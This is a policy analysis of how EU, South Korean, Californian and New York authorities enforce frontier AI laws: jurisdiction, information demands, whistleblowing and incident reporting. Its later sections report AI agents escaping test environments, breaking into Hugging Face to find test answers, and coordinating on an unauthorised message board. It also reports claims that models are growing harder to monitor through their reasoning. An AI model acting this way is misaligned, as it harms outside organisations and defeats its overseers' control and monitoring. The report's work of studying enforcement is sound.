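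A national authority can use Article 75(3) only after it has tried and failed to get the information it needs from the provider. Article 88(2) is broader and lets the authority ask the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or order changes. The authority must show that the request is necessary and proportionate for its work, so a general worry about a model may not be enough. A separate provision covers general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that an employer uses to screen job applicants. If a national authority has good reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*.

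Companies that build on a model are well placed to notice problems. The Future of Life Institute points out in its guide to enforcement that they hold some of the provider's technical documentation and know the model better than an ordinary user does. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. A small company that depends on a single supplier might still hesitate to report that supplier.

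Members of the public cannot use that channel. They can complain to a national authority or, for systems the AI Office supervises, through a separate online tool. The Institute suggests that someone worried about a model could complain to a national authority, which could then make a request under Article 88(2). Nobody has yet confirmed that the Act allows this.

The Scientific Panel's alerts are the most useful of these procedures for catastrophic risk, because a model can be dangerous before anyone can prove that its provider broke a rule. A company's complaint has to allege a breach, but the European Commission's *Article 90* requires the Panel only to have reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Panel can also have the Commission request information on its behalf.

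An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the Panel's members. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the Panel has 60 members, so 31 would have to agree. This protects providers from an alert by one anxious expert, but it could delay an alert by days in an emergency.

### Missing national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market-surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 had designated both, according to the Future of Life Institute's country tracker. Another twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither. In the spring of 2026, the Commission's own list named a single point of contact, the body that represents a country's authorities to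 the outside world, for eight member states, and three of those choices still awaited final adoption.

Even the figure of nine is open to dispute. The tracker counts Denmark as complete because a 2025 law named its Agency for Digital Government as the coordinating authority. Yet B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Perhaps the 2025 law does not cover the transparency duties that had just taken effect, which would explain the discrepancy.

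Other counts measure different things. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) identified 41 market-surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and found that two-thirds of these countries spread the work among existing sector regulators. The law firm CMS gave a far higher number in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* and warned of fragmented regulation. None of these figures measures how many authorities have the staff to carry out investigations.

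The AI Office can still supervise models despite the delay, but the delay weakens the system of requests. A request under the new Article 75(2a) must go through the country's single point of contact, so a country without one has no formal way to send it. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against member states that fail to designate an authority.

### One model, a chatbot and a medical product

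A developer might offer a model with systemic risk in the EU and run its own chatbot on it. It might also license the model to an unrelated company for use in software that helps hospital doctors diagnose infections.

The AI Office supervises the model, and no national authority can take over. Since August 2026 the Office has also been the chatbot's only supervisor under the AI Act, because the same company developed the model and the chatbot. If a hospital used the chatbot to sort patients, its national authority would still supervise it as a deployer.

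The diagnostic software is the responsibility of the national authority for medical devices, which in Finland, for example, is the Medicines Agency. If medical-device law already has equivalent procedures for dealing with unsafe products, the authority follows those instead of the AI Act's. The same authority would be responsible if the model's developer had made the software itself, because of the exception for regulated products. The AI Act's high-risk requirements for such products do not apply until August 2028, so until then the authority will rely mainly on medical-device law.

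Now suppose the developer has agreed to relax some of the model's refusals for this customer, since doctors who treat infections have good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens. Someone with a hospital login then gets help making a biological weapon, which the public chatbot would have refused to give. The medical-device authority will probably have checked whether the software's diagnoses are accurate and safe for patients, and may never have considered weapons. The AI Office will have looked at the developer's risk assessment and perhaps tested the standard model, but it may not know the hospital version exists.

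The AI Office has the legal power to deal with this. Systemic risk includes harm that spreads from a model into the products that depend on it, so the Office can question the developer about when it relaxes safeguards and for whom. It has much less direct power over the medical company, which is not a model provider. Noticing the problem and recognising that it concerns the model is harder. The medical-device authority could make a request under Article 88(2), but only if its staff recognised the model's role. The AI Office would find such cases more reliably if it routinely asked every developer about customers with relaxed safeguards.

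There may be another gap before any of these products goes on sale, because it is disputed how far the AI Act applies to models that a developer is still testing internally.

### South Korea's ministry and its neighbours

In South Korea, the science ministry (MSIT) is responsible for both models and systems. It administers the whole AI Basic Act, including the safety duties for frontier AI and the duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and lending. A company that is unsure whether its product counts as high-impact can ask the ministry to decide.

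Sector regulators still enforce their own laws. The Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves medical devices that contain AI, financial regulators supervise banks that use it, and the Personal Information Protection Commission enforces privacy law. To reduce duplication, Article 34 of the Basic Act treats operators that have taken equivalent measures under another law as having met their high-impact duties. A company selling the diagnostic software in South Korea would deal mostly with the food and drug ministry, and MSIT would be responsible for the underlying model if that model met the frontier criteria.

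MSIT has some authority over other ministries. Its minister has also been a deputy prime minister since October 2025, and a committee chaired by the president coordinates AI policy among the ministries. But other regulators can act without waiting for MSIT. In February 2025, almost a year before the Basic Act took effect, the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the privacy commission raised concerns about its handling of personal data.

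That kind of backup is unlikely to help with catastrophic risk. The privacy commission could act because DeepSeek's app collected personal data, which the commission already regulated. No sector regulator has equally clear authority over a model that evades its developer's control or helps with a cyberattack on several industries at once. If MSIT fails to act on such a model during its grace period, there is no obvious second enforcer under the Act.

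### Divided roles in California and New York

SB 53 divides the work among California agencies by task, so no single office handles a case from start to finish. Cal OES receives reports from developers, the attorney general receives reports from employees and decides whether to sue, and the Department of Technology has no role in individual cases.

This arrangement could fail if a company's confidential risk summary shows that the company has ignored a safeguard in its published framework. Cal OES would have the summary but could not sue, and the attorney general, who could, might not know it existed. SB 53 expressly allows the two offices to pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but it has no equally explicit provision for risk summaries and requires Cal OES to restrict access to them. An employee could get around this by reporting the matter to the attorney general, which makes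 the statute's protections for employees unusually important.

New York will deal with this better in one respect, because the office within DFS may, according to the law firm Davis Polk, share both incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies, including the attorney general. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so the attorney general will depend more heavily on what DFS chooses to share.

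DFS will be able to impose penalties itself, after a hearing, but only over disclosure statements and unpaid costs. Only the attorney general will be able to pursue the violations that matter most to safety, such as concealing an incident or ignoring a published framework.

### Overlap among the states

A widely available frontier model will usually fall under several state laws. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely* notes, so it may apply outside the state. From 2027, one serious incident could require separate reports to California and New York on different deadlines, and each state's attorney general could sue over a failure to report it.

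Neither California nor New York has a procedure for choosing a lead state, and complying with one state's law does not count as complying with the other's. Both states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state agency approves it, but Davis Polk found that no such standard existed.

The overlap has probably added only modest costs for companies so far. The two states require the same contents in a framework and a transparency report, so a developer can write each document once, and Davis Polk advises clients to reuse their California procedures. Costs would rise if DFS used its rule-making power to add requirements, or if two attorneys general interpreted the same framework differently.

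### The threat of federal preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but Congress removed it that July. In November, 36 state attorneys general protested a second attempt, made through the annual defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also asked whether it could use its authority over telecommunications to override state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes these efforts and announces a letter in which Rob Bonta and 23 other attorneys general argued that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI.

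President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, about a week before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

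There appears to have been no federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. SB 53 may be an unattractive target because it mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of safety policies that several had already adopted voluntarily, and because Anthropic supported the bill. The RAISE Act could still be challenged once it takes effect in January. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit would occupy lawyers the state's attorney general might otherwise use to enforce the Act.

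A more direct threat came from a broad bill in Congress, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published as a draft in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Those laws would probably have included the frontier statutes of California, New York and Illinois, since they regulate how companies develop and manage their most capable models. In exchange, the draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

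If Congress replaced state AI safety laws with a federal one, the main risk for enforcement would be a period when neither state offices nor a federal body could enforce the rules. State offices would lose their authority as soon as the federal law took effect, but a federal body would need months or years to hire people and write procedures. Congress could avoid this by letting each state law continue until the federal body was ready to enforce its replacement.

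Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They take control in January 2027, but President Trump can veto their bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this to favour light regulation because the administration wants nothing heavier. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible.

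A bill that removes state laws without replacing them now looks unlikely to pass, and a strict federal law looks unlikely to be signed. Any agreement would probably preempt some state law in exchange for some federal safety duties. Until one is reached, the states will still enforce the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers.

### One enforcer or several

One argument for having multiple enforcers is that if an agency lacks staff, comes under political pressure or misjudges a case, a second body with its own legal authority can step in. Bonta argues that state authorities are often the first to receive complaints and can respond quickly to new threats. An AI company would also find it difficult to win over three elected attorneys general at once, whereas a single federal regulator could change direction after one presidential election.

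This argument is strongest for lawsuits, because each attorney general has lawyers and can bring a case without the others' help. It is much weaker for technical work. If three state offices read the same incident report and none of them can test the model, they will learn little more than one office would. They may also compete for the same few specialists, and each may assume that another is investigating. If the states shared one technical team, each could still sue on its own, and they would not pay for the same expertise three times.

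Christoph argues for a single EU enforcer by comparing the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. GDPR enforcement has been slow across 27 countries, and critics say some national authorities lack resources and apply the law inconsistently. Having the Commission supervise model providers avoids that fragmentation.

The GDPR also shows the danger of relying on one authority. Its cross-border cases go to a lead regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. For many of the largest technology companies that country is Ireland, and regulators elsewhere often complained about waiting for the Irish authority to act. The AI Office could become a similar bottleneck. If it declines to pursue a model provider, a national authority can ask again or raise the matter with other governments but cannot take over the case.

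## Getting information out of developers

Once an enforcer has taken a case, the developer holds nearly all the facts it needs. The law requires every developer it covers to report some of them in routine filings. The enforcer has to demand the rest, and the force of those demands depends on the penalties for ignoring them or answering falsely.

### Routine filings

Under the AI Act, the AI Office receives little information by default. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The provider only has to share its technical documentation when an authority asks for it.

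The Office gets much more information from companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. They agree to give it their safety framework and, when they release a model with systemic risk, a report on how they assessed the risks and why they consider them acceptable. They may redact these documents only where national-security law requires it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and the Office has to ask companies that haven't signed for comparable material.

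In California, anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires, so outside researchers see as much of them as the state does. Developers may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed, as far as the reason for removing it allows, and keep the full text for five years, but they do not have to send it to Cal OES.

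California's quarterly risk summaries are more unusual, because they cover models a developer uses internally, possibly months before release. The AI Act has no equivalent filing. Developers submit the summaries through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and may replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one if they inform the office in writing. The statute sets no minimum length or list of contents. A company could send two reassuring paragraphs about a 200-page assessment, and SB 53 would give Cal OES no power to ask for the rest.

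Cal OES has placed the portal under its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so cybersecurity staff may well be the first to read submissions. They could recognise weak protection of a model's weights, but assessing biological-weapons risk is far outside their field.

New York's DFS will receive similar risk summaries starting in January 2027. The disclosure statements will contain no information about what a company's models can do.

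In South Korea, operators of systems that meet the frontier criteria must submit the results of their safety measures to MSIT. Most developers likely to meet those criteria are foreign, and a ministry in Seoul may struggle to get answers from a company with no staff in the country. The law therefore requires some foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative. As the International Trade Administration explains, the duty applies to a company that passes any one of these thresholds:

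- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

### Powers to demand more

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the EU its main power to demand information. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange with the provider. If it makes a formal request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. It can ask for documentation that providers must already keep and for anything else it needs to judge compliance.

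A provider risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Breaches of the safety duties themselves carry the same maximum fine, so a company cannot count on a smaller one by hiding a violation from the Office.

The Scientific Panel can also start a request for information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel member acts as rapporteur and needs authorisation from at least a third of the members. That is 20 experts, compared with 31 for an alert about a dangerous model. The lower threshold makes sense because experts often need the information to decide whether an alert is justified.

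South Korea's equivalent is the fact-finding investigation. When MSIT suspects a violation or receives a report of one, it can require the company to submit material or can send officials to the company's premises. During the grace period, the ministry is deferring most of these investigations as well as fines. The exception for serious social harm also covers human-rights violations, but an AI agent that broke into a company's computers without injuring anyone would not clearly qualify.

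MSIT has deferred investigations as well as fines, so it has largely given up its means of finding out whether the first filings are accurate. If it had deferred only the fines, it could have kept questioning companies without penalising them for early mistakes. For now, companies are asking most of the questions, and they can take them to a help desk that the Korea Software Industry Association, a trade body, runs for the ministry.

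New York's office could use its rule-making power to require, for example, full risk assessments instead of summaries from every large developer. State agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, so this power suits information DFS wants from every company every year but is too slow for questions about a recent accident. DFS can examine a bank's books because the bank needs a DFS licence to operate, but AI developers don't need one. Urgent questions will therefore probably fall to the attorney general.

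| Enforcer | What arrives routinely | What it can demand | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Notices of systemic-risk models; frameworks and model reports from Code signatories | Documents and answers under Article 91 | Lawyers dispute its reach over internal testing |
| MSIT | Results of safety measures | Material and inspections through fact-finding investigations | It has deferred most investigations |
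| Cal OES | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Nothing further under SB 53 | It cannot compel answers to follow-up questions |
| California attorney general | Reports from employees | Documents, by subpoena under general state law | The office has to know what to ask for |
| New York's DFS office, from January 2027 | Disclosure statements; incident reports; risk summaries | New kinds of report, by writing rules | Rule-making is slow |

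### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office could not compel model providers to answer questions during the first year they had duties under the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel in the meantime. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission did not appoint the panel's experts until June 2026, so nobody could raise an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

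That same June, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that information requests and model access would become mandatory in August (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Until then the Office had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. He saw it from the companies' side, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

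The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes that each was titled "Simple request for information". The phrase probably comes from EU competition law, where a company cannot be fined for ignoring a simple request, though it is not allowed to give a misleading answer. If the company doesn't reply, the Commission can adopt a decision that compels it to. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar escalation under the AI Act, in which the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

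Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests about safety, but she did not say which developers or how many. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

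In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, quotes, Virkkunen summarised the safety topics as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Her August interview and her remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October add some detail:

- **Security:** How do developers protect models and physical infrastructure, and prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model? Do they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of?
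- **External evaluation:** How much access do outside evaluators get, and what does the company do with safety recommendations from outside?
- **Monitoring:** How does the company watch the way people use a model after its release?

A separate set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were sparse or missing. The requests may have gone to so many companies because outsiders can see that a summary is missing but can't see a weak security procedure. They are also an early example of how other duties under a broad law compete with catastrophic risk for staff time.

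Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Relying on dialogue saves effort and rewards companies for cooperating. But the fine for incomplete or misleading information is easiest to apply to an answer to a formal request, so the Office will find it harder to prove a violation if a company leaves something out of an informal conversation.

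### The follow-up to OpenAI and Anthropic

The next requests concerned incidents from the summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems, including those of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews reporting that Constantin summarises. On 9 October, the news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) already described the Commission's demand.

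On the same day the Scientific Panel held a special meeting. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists its subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well models can be monitored, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. Panel members then contributed questions to the requests. The Office asked the companies about every instance of a model breaching containment, whether these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

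The request covered all breaches, including any that nobody would otherwise have known to ask about. A question about the Hugging Face intrusion alone would have covered only an event that OpenAI had already made public. A company that omits a breach has given an incomplete answer and can be fined for it.

In November the Commission pressed both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, it also wanted information about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers often oversee an agent by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. If that reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing, developers lose a safeguard and the logs the Office requests become less useful as evidence.

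In early December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was still assessing both companies' replies. People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, more than three months had passed since the first requests. That is quick for an EU investigation, but leading developers can release several new models in the same time.

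The companies may also have a legal reason to resist. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both sets of incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Commission might answer that the incidents reveal a failure of risk assessment, a possibility Bloomberg's sources mentioned. It could also point out that both companies already sell models in the EU and must assess those models' risks.

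The EU AI Office is the best-equipped enforcer, but its authority over models still in testing is disputed. California's law is clearer, because it expressly requires developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office has no power to examine a model.

### Subpoenas under American consumer law

American authorities also responded to the summer's incidents by demanding information, but they relied on older, more general powers. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports one such demand. A subpoena is a court-enforceable order to produce documents or testimony. SB 53 grants no subpoena power, so California's attorney general has to use the office's investigative powers under general state law.

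Fifteen other states sent OpenAI a joint letter. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the signatories, which include Alabama, Texas and Florida but none of the three states with a frontier statute. The signatories demanded that OpenAI preserve all documents and communications related to the Hugging Face intrusion and protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. They also called on the company to stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe.

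A letter cannot by itself compel a company to do anything, but the demand to preserve documents matters because a company that destroys evidence after receiving one can face penalties in a later lawsuit. The attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

At federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents. Stanciuc reported in October that OpenAI had promised to "engage constructively" (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Article 91 gives the AI Office no comparable way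 to question an executive under oath. Oral testimony can reveal more than a written reply that lawyers have spent weeks editing.

Consumer law is available everywhere. Alabama has no frontier statute, but its attorney general could still join a demand for information within months of an accident. But the investigation has to concern something consumer law prohibits, usually a deceptive or unfair business practice. When an agent escapes during a test, the immediate victims are other organisations, not customers who bought a faulty product, so an investigator would have to find a misleading promise about safety, a leak of personal data or some other harm to consumers.

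California's frontier AI law, SB 53, could make deceptive safety claims easier to find. A company that publishes one safety procedure and follows another may have deceived its customers as well as violated SB 53. Another state's attorney general could then use the California document in a consumer case. Nobody has yet tested this in court, and a careful company could reduce its legal risk by promising less.

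### Employees, customers and the public

Filings and demands for information both depend on what a company decides to write down, but an employee can reveal what it left out. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, in addition to its complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on a model. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the tool as a secure and confidential way for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations.

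Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. Many people who work on the most capable models, however, live in the United States. They can send evidence to Brussels but may struggle to use European employment law against an American employer who dismisses them.

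California's own protection is closer to those researchers but narrower. SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

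An engineer on another team who saw a safety test fail might fall outside that definition, as would an independent contractor. California's general labour law gives the engineer some protection, because it covers employees who report violations of law. It helps less when a model is dangerous but the company has broken no rule, which could easily happen with frontier AI.

Under the RAISE Act, New York's employees rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which also covers substantial dangers to public health or safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act creates no special channel for developers' staff. People can report suspected violations to the science ministry (MSIT). A report could normally lead to a fact-finding investigation, but the ministry may set it aside during the grace period.

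### What written answers leave out

All these laws depend on numbers that developers calculate themselves, including the count of training computation that is the starting point for deciding whether a law applies to a model. In an open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain object that the most demanding duties rest on "self-declarations". They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. An enforcer might check a developer's computing figure against records from its cloud provider or data centres, which would be much easier than repeating an evaluation.

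Penalties for false statements help only if someone notices that a statement is false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The EU can also fine companies for negligent answers. But an official cannot tell whether a test environment is secure just by reading a company's claim that it is. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in June 2026. They have to read companies' replies on top of their other work.

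Confidentiality makes errors harder to find, but there are good reasons for it. A full description of a model's safeguards could help someone defeat them, and companies will write more candidly if competitors cannot read their answers. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports, risk summaries and employees' reports from California's public-records law. The AI Office can reduce the risk of missed errors by consulting the Scientific Panel, whose members have signed confidentiality declarations. SB 53 does not give Cal OES a similar panel.

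After the Hugging Face intrusion, six research groups reported that the agents had passed messages through at least ten other sites that the companies had not publicly disclosed, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The AI Office could check whether a company's confidential reply mentions those sites, which outside researchers cannot do. An omission would give the Office reason to doubt the rest of the reply.

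## Learning of dangerous incidents in time

An enforcer can't ask about incidents it doesn't know about, so the EU, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain events. Deadlines range from one to 15 days, but so far the definition of a reportable event has mattered more. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California's emergency office concluded that state law did not require a report.

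### What developers must report

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Under the statute's text in AGORA, any of four things qualifies:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
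4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

Stolen weights and loss of control are reportable only if someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's most capable model, the company would have nothing to report under the weights clause until the theft led to an injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk presumably has to reach the threshold for such a risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed.

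A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to Cal OES, but the office has to review only those from developers.

New York and Illinois shorten the main deadline to 72 hours and use essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a company there could more easily argue that it had discovered nothing until its internal investigation was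 over.

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also inform national authorities where appropriate. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
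- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than California's because it includes indirect harm and can cover property damage far below $1 billion. It still requires that harm has already happened, and it has no equivalent of California's deception clause.

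The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it. They run from when a company learns that its model was involved:

- **two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to another computer;
- **ten days** for a death;
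- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules.

Companies get longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack may still be spreading, while working out whether a model contributed to a death can take time. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

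In its published reporting template, the Commission makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Companies might otherwise wait to report until their lawyers had decided who was at fault.

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets no separate deadline for reporting incidents, so the science ministry (MSIT) would learn of one mainly through frontier operators' general safety filings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, about seven months after South Korea's National Assembly passed the Act.

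| Law | Reportable event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Cal OES; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | DFS office; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger |
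| Illinois's Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as SB 53 | 72 hours | IEMA-OHS; attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; two to 15 days for Code signatories | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| AI Basic Act | No separate category | None for individual incidents | MSIT, through general safety filings |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure this accurately. It had tried to isolate the models from the internet, but they got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, though no human had told them to attack the company.

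OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Those figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to work at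 OpenAI for a total of six days.

OpenAI's timeline starts two months before the attack:

- **12 May:** An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents.
- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and unauthorised internet access.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage. Its repairs clear the message board, but the people leading the response do not know what the agents have been using it for.
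- **10 July:** Agents find login details for Hugging Face and begin to use them.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring detects suspicious activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly discloses its role.

Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Even a one-hour reporting deadline starting on 19 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face. A report in late May could have given the authorities about six weeks' warning, but only if OpenAI had recognised what its team had seen and the law had treated it as reportable.

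### Why Cal OES found nothing to report

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Most of the statute supports his interpretation.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the clauses on loss of control and stolen weights both require death or bodily injury, and there was none. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the intrusion resembled both. But it fell far short of the definition's threshold of 50 casualties, and apparently also of its threshold of $1 billion in damage.

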